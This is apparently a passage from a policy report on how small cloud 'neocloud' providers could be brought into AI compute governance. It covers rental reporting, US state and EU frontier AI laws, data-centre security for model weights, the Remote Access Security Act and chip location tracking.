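Customers reasonably worry that a company hired to run their machines will report on them to the government. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) makes the most developed legal case for this concern. The largest cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and let customers encrypt it with keys the companies don't hold. Lu argues that a customer who takes these precautions can reasonably expect privacy. If the government orders a cloud company to inspect the data, the company may be acting as the government's agent, and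 the inspection may be a search that violates the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

Her other argument concerns the cloud companies' own rights. American courts have often treated computer code as speech, so an order to write software that decrypts customers' data could be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Lu particularly criticizes the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal because it would have required reports on models with potentially dangerous capabilities. A cloud company can count chips from its bills, but it can hardly judge a model's capabilities without looking at the model or its training data.

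Lu largely accepts the main reply, that oversight can work without access to the content. She considers reports of objective measures, such as processing power and training time, constitutionally permissible. Under the third-party doctrine in American law, people also have weaker privacy rights over information they have given to a company. Lu thinks the doctrine may apply to records of use but not to encrypted content.

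This reply works well for a monthly total, but less well for detailed physical readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their nine readings preserve privacy because they reveal nothing about the code or data. But they also cite a 2022 study in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Ten million power readings a second could likewise reveal more than whether a workload is training. A sensible limit would be for the seller to analyse detailed readings itself, delete them soon afterwards and report only the result.

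Combining sellers' records also creates a commercial risk that one seller's records alone do not. Anyone who saw the combined total for each lab could tell when a lab had started a large training run, and perhaps guess when it would release a model. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that information. Encrypting the training data would not protect it, because the totals come from bills.

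### Three ways to join the records

Each of the four neoclouds in the example could report its rental to a government office. The report would need to include the customer's legal name and ultimate parent, the type and number of chips, and the hours rented. The office could then add the four rentals together, even if the developer had signed each contract through a different subsidiary. The reports would also have to identify any capacity the customer was reselling, or the office would count some chips twice.

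A government can compel these reports and keep them from competitors, but its authority usually ends at the border. If the four neoclouds were in Texas, Norway, Japan and Malaysia, each might report to a different office, and the governments would have to exchange the results. Malaysia is beginning to collect related data. Its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help the government estimate how much computing the country has, but not how much any one customer uses.

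Sellers could instead set up a shared registry, extending Egan and Heim's proposal that they exchange information about customers who split their orders. Each seller would enter its large rentals, and the registry would return a warning when a customer's total passed an agreed level, without having to name the other sellers. A registry could cover several countries and warn a seller before it signed a contract, which a monthly government report could not do. But membership would probably be voluntary, and a neocloud that stayed out might attract the customers who most wanted to avoid attention. Competition authorities might also object to rivals pooling information about their customers.

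The remaining option is for the customer to declare its total use. Only the customer knows whether four rentals were used for one model or twelve, and how much computing it did in its own data centres, which no seller's records cover. A declaration would cost a small seller almost nothing, but a customer with something to hide can lie. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that sellers compare declarations with the results of automated classification and follow up when the two disagree.

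It seems most practical for the developer to declare its rentals to a government office that also receives sellers' reports, because the office could expose a false declaration without having every report. If the developer declared only one of its four rentals, or 2.6 × 10^25 operations, reports from any two of the neoclouds would add up to twice that amount. If only one neocloud reported, its figure would match the false declaration and so would not expose it.

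## Judging a frontier lab's use of a small provider

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all place their frontier AI duties on the company that develops a model. A neocloud that hosts the training has no duties to regulators under these laws, though its contract may require it to help the lab comply. Most of the lab's duties concern the model, so they still apply when the lab rents compute from another company.

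### Which labs the laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the state's House had passed it by 110 votes to none.

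All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A lab that does its main training with one neocloud and its reasoning training with another must therefore add the operations from both. The fuller duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

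Revenue is a poor guide to how much compute a company can rent. A new lab could spend billions of dollars of its investors' money on a 10^26 run before it had sold anything. It would have to publish a short transparency report when it released the model, and report critical incidents, but none of the three states would require it to have a security framework. The clauses on fines for breaching the reporting duties name only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored them.

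The EU's AI Act calls the lab the "provider" of the model, though in the cloud business the provider is the company that rents out the machines. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the lab's revenue. A cluster of 2,048 H100s could reach that threshold in under five months but would need almost four years to reach California's threshold of 10^26, so an ordinary neocloud is much more likely to host a model that the EU regulates than one that California does.

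A voluntary code of practice sets out how labs can show they comply with the EU AI Act. The underlying rules apply from 2 August 2025, with a two-year grace period for models already on the market (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

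| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; security framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
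| Security | The lab's own published practices for unreleased weights | The lab's own published practices for unreleased weights | The lab's own published practices for unreleased weights | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
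| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty on the compute seller | None | None | None | None |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The location of the machines can also make a lab subject to a law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A model running at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site would be covered even if nobody in New York used it. Location will seldom determine whether the Act applies, since any large lab has customers in New York.

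New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. A privately held lab must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, a much stricter threshold than the 25% in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud customers. Neither state requires the statement to include where the lab rents its computing power.

### Security, incidents and audits on rented machines

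SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". A neocloud's technician would be an external party. The law does not exempt rented machines, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes the storage of a model.

California's law sets no minimum standard of security. A lab could arguably comply by describing its general practices without mentioning rented sites. A specific promise about those sites is more useful, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 called for the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment. A reviewer should look for a similar commitment in the lab's current framework.

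The word "unreleased" plainly covers a model still in training, but it may cause trouble when a lab sells access to a finished model and keeps the weights secret. Such a model could count as released because customers can use it, or as unreleased because the weights are secret. Labs will probably use much of the computing they rent from neoclouds to serve customers this way, so if the clause covers only models that customers cannot yet use, it will miss many copies of the weights.

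New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, requires the lab to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The bill also lets a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services require further reports. The department already makes banks and insurers set security standards for outside companies that can reach their data, so asking a lab about its neoclouds would be a natural next step.

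EU law deals with the building more directly. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the lab to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). This duty applies whoever owns the infrastructure, although a recital quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds the words "if appropriate". The code of practice covers physical security and insider risks (ASIS International). Its measures include limiting physical access to data centres, inspecting them, and checking the backgrounds of contractors who might obtain the weights. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

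Incident reporting rules give weaker coverage when an outside provider holds the model. In California, New York and Illinois, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder copied a model from a neocloud's servers but had not yet used it, the lab would normally have no duty to tell those states. Under the stricter EU code, a lab is expected to report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved.

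The lab's deadline also depends on what the neocloud tells it. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois start when the lab learns enough to believe an incident has occurred, and the 15 days in California start when the lab discovers the incident. A neocloud that finds an intruder and keeps quiet for a month therefore delays the lab's report to the state by a month without breaking any of these laws. The neocloud's employees can report an incident because each state must accept reports from the public, but their employment contracts may discourage this.

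Only Illinois requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The auditor must assess the lab's internal controls, including who is responsible for making its contractors follow the framework. A neocloud is plausibly a contractor, so the audit could cover how the lab supervises it.

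The Act mentions "on-premise review" only as a restriction the lab may impose to stop the auditor from taking documents away. It does not entitle the auditor to enter someone else's data centre.

New York's RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm. A lab could use this argument to blame a careless neocloud, but the state would have no claim against the neocloud under the Act.

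### Questions about the site

The lab can control a neocloud only through their contract, so a reviewer has to read the contract and then check what happens at the site. Suppose a lab rents a whole cluster of bare-metal servers from a neocloud, which leases the building from a former bitcoin miner.

**Who administers the servers?** The lab controls the operating system, but the neocloud runs the separate management network. Each server has a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which works even when the main machine is off. Someone who controls the BMC can restart the server and load different software. The reviewer needs the names and employers of everyone with access to the BMCs, including the server maker's repair staff. A lab can reduce the risk by encrypting the disks with keys that only the lab holds and by checking each time a server starts that nobody has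 altered its software.

**Who can reach the weights?** A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could carry it out of the building in 80 seconds. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit a second would stretch the transfer to more than two hours, giving the lab some chance to notice. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025. The reviewer should also ask how many copies of the weights exist and whether the chips keep them encrypted while the model runs, because encrypted disks don't protect weights already loaded into memory.

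**How does the neocloud separate its tenants?** Renting whole servers avoids the most obvious problem, sharing a machine with another customer, but tenants may still share network switches, storage and the management network. The servers may have had an earlier tenant, so the reviewer should ask whether the neocloud reinstalls the firmware, the software built into the hardware, before each rental.

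**Who reports a breach, and to whom?** The first sign of a breach may be a broken lock that the landlord finds or a strange login that the neocloud sees. If the landlord had 24 hours to tell the neocloud, and the neocloud had another 24 to tell the lab, the lab might not know for two days. If the lab then took the 72 hours New York allows, the state might not hear about the incident for five days. The contracts should set shorter deadlines and require notice of suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones.

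**May an auditor enter?** A lab can give an auditor the right to enter only if the neocloud's contract with the lab and the neocloud's lease both allow inspections. The reviewer should check that both cover auditors chosen by the lab and visits at short notice. If the lab leases the building directly, as Anthropic does in Kentucky, it can negotiate these terms with the landlord.

### RAND's security levels

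A reviewer also needs to know roughly how much protection is enough. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. They define five security levels by the attacker each should stop: amateurs at level 1, professional opportunists at level 2, criminal gangs and insiders at level 3, the standard operations of leading state hackers at level 4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. They thought that no lab could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so might take years and need government help.

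The levels describe how well a lab protects every copy of its weights, wherever it is, so a neocloud doesn't have a level of its own. A lab might reach level 3 in its own offices but lose the benefit if one technician acting alone at a rented site could copy the model. The reviewer should base the lab's rating on the worst-protected copy.

RAND's scale also makes it easier to see that the states set no minimum standard. A lab could publish a framework aimed at level 2, follow it, and train a model that foreign governments wanted to steal, all while complying with SB 53.

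### What certificates and ratings show

Neoclouds usually answer questions about security with certificates. In 2025 CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda all advertised SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent accountant examines whether a company's stated controls worked over several months. Another common certificate, ISO 27001, shows that a company has a system for managing security risks. Both are worth having, but neither involves testing whether the company could stop a foreign intelligence service.

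A company decides which services and sites its SOC 2 report covers, and it may leave out controls that another company operates. A neocloud that leases its buildings can therefore have a clean report that excludes the locks, cameras and guards. A data centre that has just opened cannot have a Type II report, because the accountant has to test months of operation. A Type II report on TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, for example, is unlikely before 2028.

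The best-known independent comparison is ClusterMAX, a set of ratings by SemiAnalysis, the commercial research firm that also published Patel and Nishball's guide. SemiAnalysis tests GPU clouds, interviews their customers and ranks the sellers in tiers. In the November 2025 edition, only CoreWeave was in the top tier. Security was one of ten categories, which also included price, storage and reliability.

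A high rating is therefore evidence that a seller is competent, but little evidence that it could protect a frontier model. The 2025 edition put Fluidstack a tier above AWS and Google Cloud, but that does not mean Fluidstack is harder for spies to break into. SemiAnalysis also sells research to companies and investors in this industry. Low ratings are more useful, because SemiAnalysis marks sellers down for lacking even basic certificates.

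A reviewer can ask more concrete questions about disclosed flaws. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a weakness in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use GPUs. A customer could use a three-line file to escape its container and take over the whole server, including other customers' data and models. The risk is serious where customers share a server but minor for a lab that rents the whole machine.

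Bare metal has a different weak point, the BMC. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a small change to the BMC's firmware and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the change was still there. A hostile tenant could have left spying software for the next customer in the same way. In March 2025 Eclypsium reported another flaw, in BMC software that several server makers use, which let an attacker log in without a password. The US government's cybersecurity agency later listed it among flaws that attackers were exploiting.

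These cases don't show that neoclouds are less secure than hyperscalers. IBM is a large company, and the 2025 flaws were in products that sellers of every size use. Sellers differ in how quickly they install the fixes, and a reviewer can ask when they did so.

### Whether the provider could suspend the lab

The fourth role that Heim and colleagues describe, the enforcer, depends on sellers cutting off customers that break the rules. CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 gives some idea of what that would cost a seller when one customer dominates its business. CoreWeave's dominant customer is Microsoft, used here as a proxy for a frontier lab in the same position.

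Microsoft's 67% share of revenue came to about $3.4 billion that year, so a month without its payments would have cost CoreWeave about $285 million in revenue. CoreWeave would have saved some electricity, but its rent, staff and loan payments would have continued. In November 2025 it told investors to expect about $1.2 billion of interest for the year, or $100 million a month, so the lost revenue would have covered nearly three months' interest.

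CoreWeave could probably survive the loss of $285 million from the lost month, but it might not survive its lenders' reaction. About $7.5 billion of its debt in mid-2026 was due within a year. Companies like CoreWeave normally repay part of such debt with new loans, which they get on the strength of their customer contracts. A lender that saw the main customer's payments stop might refuse a new loan or, depending on the agreement, demand early repayment of an old one.

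The customer could also leave permanently. If it held 35% of the backlog, the most any customer could have held at the end of 2025, CoreWeave would lose about $23 billion in future revenue, roughly 80 times the cost of the month's suspension.

How much it would cost CoreWeave to suspend a customer depends heavily on a contract that outsiders can't read. If the contract allows suspension for breaking the law, the take-or-pay clause might require the customer to keep paying while its machines sit idle, in which case the suspension would cost CoreWeave very little at first. If CoreWeave acted on suspicion and was wrong, it might lose the payments and owe damages. A seller in that position has good reason to wait for proof, which it will rarely get from network readings and power meters.

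Anthropic's arrangement with Fluidstack is harder still, because Anthropic reportedly owns the chips. Fluidstack could stop maintaining the equipment, or the landlord could turn off the power, but either step would be more complicated than closing an account. If Fluidstack lost its income as a result, it would still owe TeraWulf about $31 million a month in rent at Lake Mariner. Google, which invests in Anthropic, has guaranteed part of that rent and might have to pay it if a rule were enforced against Anthropic.

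Suspension would also affect the lab's customers, because a neocloud has to cut off the whole account. Stopping a forbidden training run might shut down a service that hospitals or software companies rely on, so even a regulator with no interest in the neocloud's finances would find suspension an unattractive penalty. A small seller can realistically suspend a small customer or stop a new rental from starting, but I doubt it would switch off the lab that pays for its data centres unless a government ordered it to.

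### Regulating the lab alone

A neocloud's inability to discipline a lab may not matter, because that isn't its job. The lab knows what its model can do, decides whether to release it and employs the people who understand the risks. It is also easier to find than the several companies that supply its chips, power and buildings. If a lab breaks SB 53, the Attorney General can sue it directly, and CoreWeave's dependence on its customers doesn't affect the case. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and rules for every small host would add to that burden.

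For a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, this seems largely right. A neocloud that gets two-thirds of its revenue from one lab would find it almost impossible to suspend that lab, but that dependence also lets the lab insist on background checks, a separate network and a right of inspection. The lab has more power over the neocloud's security than most regulators would have, and a law that holds the lab responsible gives it a reason to use that power.

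The reason may be weak, however. Anthropic's deal with Nscale works out at about $860,000 an hour, so California's largest fine for a violation would cover about 70 minutes of the deal. The lab has much stronger commercial reasons to protect its weights, since a thief could take a product that cost billions to make, but those reasons existed before the law did. A fine also doesn't recover a stolen model. If the theft happens because a neocloud left its management network open, the neocloud's poor security matters a great deal, whichever company the law holds responsible.

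The argument also assumes that the regulator knows who the lab is. It works badly for a developer that hides behind a broker, has no assets in the United States or Europe, or denies that its model passed the threshold. A neocloud may be the only company within a regulator's reach that has dealt with such a developer. The low-revenue lab with a 10^26-operation training run is an intermediate case, because it must report incidents but has no security framework for anyone to check.

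Even an honest lab's declarations are hard to verify from the lab's own documents. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and it must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". For a model trained on rented machines, the sellers' bills are among the few records that could allow such verification, but SB 53 gives the state no right to ask for them.

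## Drafting a duty that small sellers can meet

A government that wants a neocloud's records needs a law that binds the neocloud. Since 2024, Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which could provide a basis for one. It would let BIS regulate the rental of advanced chips directly, whereas the remote access rule of November 2026 works through shipments of the chips. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

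### Where the bill stands in the Senate

An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the current Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reported that the bill still had not cleared the Senate on 17 November 2026. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

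Part of what RASA aims to do may become law through the annual defence bill. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three other measures to that bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. McCormick supports those provisions. Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the defence bill, so it is unclear how closely the provisions follow RASA.

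### What counts as a covered service

The House text applies when a foreign person uses "a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service" to access anything under US export jurisdiction. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. S. 3519 covers only IaaS, as the US standards agency NIST defines it, and only customers from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea.

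The table applies both bills to six rentals of advanced American chips. Neither bill imposes a licence requirement by itself, so the entries show what BIS would have the power to regulate.

| Use of the chips | House text, H.R. 2683 | Senate text, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company rents bare-metal servers in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| The same company trains a model on a managed platform there | Yes | No |
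| Its Singapore subsidiary rents the servers | Yes | Arguable, since the subsidiary may count as a Singapore company |
| The Shanghai company rents servers in Texas | Yes | Yes |
| It connects to its own servers in a Malaysian landlord's building | Yes | Probably not, since nobody sells it a cloud service |
| A German company rents servers in Norway | Yes, if the Secretary finds a serious risk | No |

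The second row shows the main complaint in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. On a managed platform, which NIST calls platform as a service (PaaS), the seller runs the operating system and training tools, and the customer supplies the code and data. A developer that could no longer rent bare metal could train the same model on such a platform. IAPS would therefore add PaaS to the definition, along with any managed service on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

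The narrow definition would also treat small sellers unfairly. Neoclouds mostly rent out bare metal, while the hyperscalers also sell managed platforms. The Senate wording would cover nearly everything a typical neocloud sells but would exempt some of a hyperscaler's products. A restricted customer would then have a reason to move from the small seller to the large one.

IAPS's amendment would leave another gap because it keeps NIST's terms. NIST treats IaaS as a form of cloud computing, which it defines partly by pooled resources and capacity that the customer can expand quickly. Like the wording of the EU's NIS2 directive, this definition leaves doubt about whether long bare-metal contracts are covered. The House's phrase "network connection" avoids that doubt.

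The House text also appears to cover software as a service (SaaS), in which the customer uses a finished program over the internet. That would give BIS clear power over access to AI models as well as chips. BIS has already tested the limits of its current powers. IAPS describes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. It was unclear whether the letter covered people who only used the models online.

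IAPS does not think this is a reason to leave SaaS out, because a statute could set limits on a power that BIS now improvises. But a small firm that sells a chatbot might then have to check every foreign user, even if it rents only eight chips. Congress could avoid this by covering model access in a separate provision and limiting the duty on compute sellers to customers who control how a substantial number of chips are used.

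### What a statute would add to the chip rule

Under RASA, the rental itself could require a licence, even if no hardware changed hands. BIS could regulate a neocloud in Texas that rents 10,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai, a rental that the November rule probably doesn't cover. It could also regulate rentals of chips already installed abroad without arguing that a new customer amounts to a transfer of the machines.

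A statute would also settle an argument about BIS's authority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) notes that for nearly twenty years cloud companies have based their compliance on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. A neocloud could still challenge the details of a new rule, but it would find it much harder to argue that Congress never authorized BIS to regulate the service.

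RASA would not itself require a neocloud to identify its customers. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that BIS would still have to decide which items, countries and licence requirements to include. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports JPMorgan's view that the authorities might have to make Asian cloud companies verify their customers and obtain licences. Unless Congress writes the other terms of the duty into the bill, BIS will set them too.

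McCormick argues that the bill is needed because BIS cannot require a licence when "bad actors" train models on American chips they reach remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants export law to treat cloud computing like physical chips. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced computing by about 60%. If that figure is roughly right, controls on shipments alone do not cover a large part of China's supply.

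Nvidia has moved towards the supporters' position. In July 2026 it said the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In the following months it warned chip buyers that RASA could expose them to legal action. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia urged Congress to give the new remote access rules a basis in statute. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure over its sales to Megaspeed, and its request falls short of endorsing RASA. A law that merely confirmed the November rule could keep the threshold of 12 million TPP, while RASA would let BIS set a lower one.

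### Exempting small rentals instead of small firms

An exemption for firms with few employees or low revenue is simple to apply and protects the sellers least able to hire compliance staff. But a firm can handle a lot of computing with very few people, as Megaspeed did. A restricted customer could also seek out exempt firms.

An exemption based on the size of the rental fits the cost of the check better. Suppose the check takes 20 minutes of an employee's time, which costs about $17. A customer who rents eight H100s for four hours, at $2 an hour each, pays $64. At the 8% operating margin in McKinsey's model, the seller makes about $5, so the check costs more than three times the profit. A customer who rents 100 H100s for a month pays $146,000, so the cost of the check is negligible.

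If small rentals were exempt, a marketplace could leave most students and hobbyists alone and check only its largest accounts. Customers would probably split their orders among sellers to stay under the limit. If the exemption covered rentals of fewer than 100 H100s, a customer who wanted 758 of them would need eight sellers. A much higher limit would make splitting easier, and a much lower one would bring back the cost of checking people who rent a single server. A shared registry could catch some of the split orders.

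The limit should be set in TPP, because a limit on the number of chips would become looser with each new generation. About 44 B200s or 29 B300s match the performance of 100 H100s. The law should also let the agency revise the limit without waiting for Congress.

### Who answers for a resale

If a neocloud in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a broker in Singapore, the simplest rule would make each company responsible for checking its own customers. The neocloud could do this easily because it would have only one company to check. But if Singapore had no equivalent law, no one would have to check the broker's customers.

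The law could instead make the Norwegian neocloud responsible for the final user, since it operates the machines and can switch them off. The broker would be reluctant to help, because a neocloud that knows the user's name can offer the user a lower price next time. Confidentiality clauses may also stop the broker from naming the user.

Companies can also pass a duty down by contract. Nvidia could require a promise from the server maker, which would require the same promise from the neocloud, and so on to the final user. This works in countries where BIS has no inspectors, and a small seller could copy the clause from its supplier. But these promises are hard to enforce, because a company can normally sue only the party it has a contract with, and it loses revenue if it cuts that party off. Someone who buys second-hand chips may never have made the promise.

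As a workable compromise, the broker could tell the neocloud where the user's ultimate parent is headquartered and give the user's name only to the regulator. The neocloud would have to end the rental if the broker refused to do either. A dishonest broker could still lie about the headquarters, but the regulator would have a name to investigate. The neocloud would not have to find the user itself.

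### What evidence is enough

The House definition includes access on a "negligent basis", which Freshfields reads as covering someone who should have known that remote access was taking place. If BIS applied this to sellers, the standard would be stricter than the November rule's knowledge test. BIS may not be able to do so, because the phrase describes access "by a foreign person", so the negligence might be the customer's. A hyperscaler has lawyers to argue the point, but a neocloud with thirty employees needs to know in advance which records will protect it.

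The law could give it that certainty through a safe harbour, a list of checks that normally satisfies the duty. For a large rental, the seller might need:

- the customer's entry in a company register
- the names of its owners and the headquarters of its ultimate parent
- a signed statement about resale
- fresh answers when the owner or payer changes, or when use rises sharply

But people who want to deceive the seller can read the list too. The appliance company that set up a Malaysian shell to buy 2,400 H100s could have prepared a false ownership chart as easily as it registered the shell. The protection should therefore not apply to a seller that ignores an obvious warning sign, such as a huge order from a company with no visible business.

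Certification would move much of the judgement to an approved auditor, who would inspect a neocloud's customer checks each year. Chip suppliers and resellers could then rely on the certificate instead of sending their own questionnaires. For a small neocloud, one audit might be cheaper than answering questionnaires from six suppliers. BIS has some experience with this, because in 2024 it let foreign data centres apply for approval to receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment.

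A certificate becomes misleading if the neocloud chooses a lenient auditor or changes its customers soon after the audit. The conditions for certification can also favour large companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have approved companies operating worldwide only if they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one country outside a favoured group. A neocloud whose only data centre was in Malaysia could not have met that limit. Certification for small sellers should depend on how well they know their customers, without requiring them to have data centres in several countries.

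### Who enforces the duty

BIS is the obvious enforcer for rules about Chinese customers, because it already controls the chips that sellers want. It is a less natural choice to enforce a duty to report large American training runs, which are not exports. A domestic AI regulator could collect those reports and pass the ones that concern export controls to BIS.

A regulator could also require large sellers to get a licence before renting out computing above a certain scale. McKinsey counts ten to fifteen neoclouds at meaningful scale in the United States, so even with the hyperscalers included, the regulator might have only about twenty companies to supervise. It could inspect them regularly and set security conditions before a lab started using their data centres. Small sellers would need no licence. That exemption suits a law concerned with frontier training but works badly for export control,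 because a restricted customer needs only 758 H100s in one data centre to exceed the November threshold.

Licensing could also protect existing licence holders from competition. If approval took a year, a new neocloud might have to pay for idle chips while its licensed competitors signed the customers. Revoking a large seller's licence would disrupt all of its customers, so the regulator would need smaller penalties as well.

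Chip suppliers can enforce a duty faster than any agency by refusing to sell, but they are poor substitutes for a regulator because the neoclouds are their customers. The Megaspeed investigation also raised questions about the government's independence from Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The report does not show that Nvidia received favourable treatment, but a regulator that depends on the supplier for information should have its own inspectors.

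### Location checks in the chips

Supporters of the Chip Security Act instead want chipmakers to track advanced chips abroad and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The act is another of the three measures that Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill on 3 December. Eastland reports that the text is set to direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for chips sent abroad. Like the rest of the package, the act had not yet become law.

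Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill as drafted in November allowed three methods: inspecting the building, accepting a company's attestation, or having the chip send a signal. The third method measures the signal's delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out Beijing, unless someone has copied the chip's identity to another machine that answers in its place.

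The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that the signal was also the cheapest of the three methods, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

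Nvidia plans to require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends readings to Nvidia. On Blackwell and newer chips, the program can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The article does not mention this check for the older generation that includes the H100. A bare-metal customer could remove the program, so the neocloud would have to require customers to keep it running. Some labs may not want to send Nvidia readings from their machines.

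Nvidia has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Location checks are cheap for a small seller and would have helped establish where Megaspeed's chips went, but they don't show who is using a chip. When INF Tech rented its 2,300 chips in Jakarta, every chip could have reported its true location and passed. Regulating remote use therefore still requires the customer check.

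Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year, in which operators would need a licence and each advanced chip would have to verify it before connecting. This would cover second-hand buyers who had never dealt with Nvidia. It would also create a way to disable chips remotely, which the Chip Security Act does not. Nvidia has opposed such built-in controls, arguing that security should not depend on a single point of failure. It compares them with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read protected messages.

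### Costs that favour the hyperscalers

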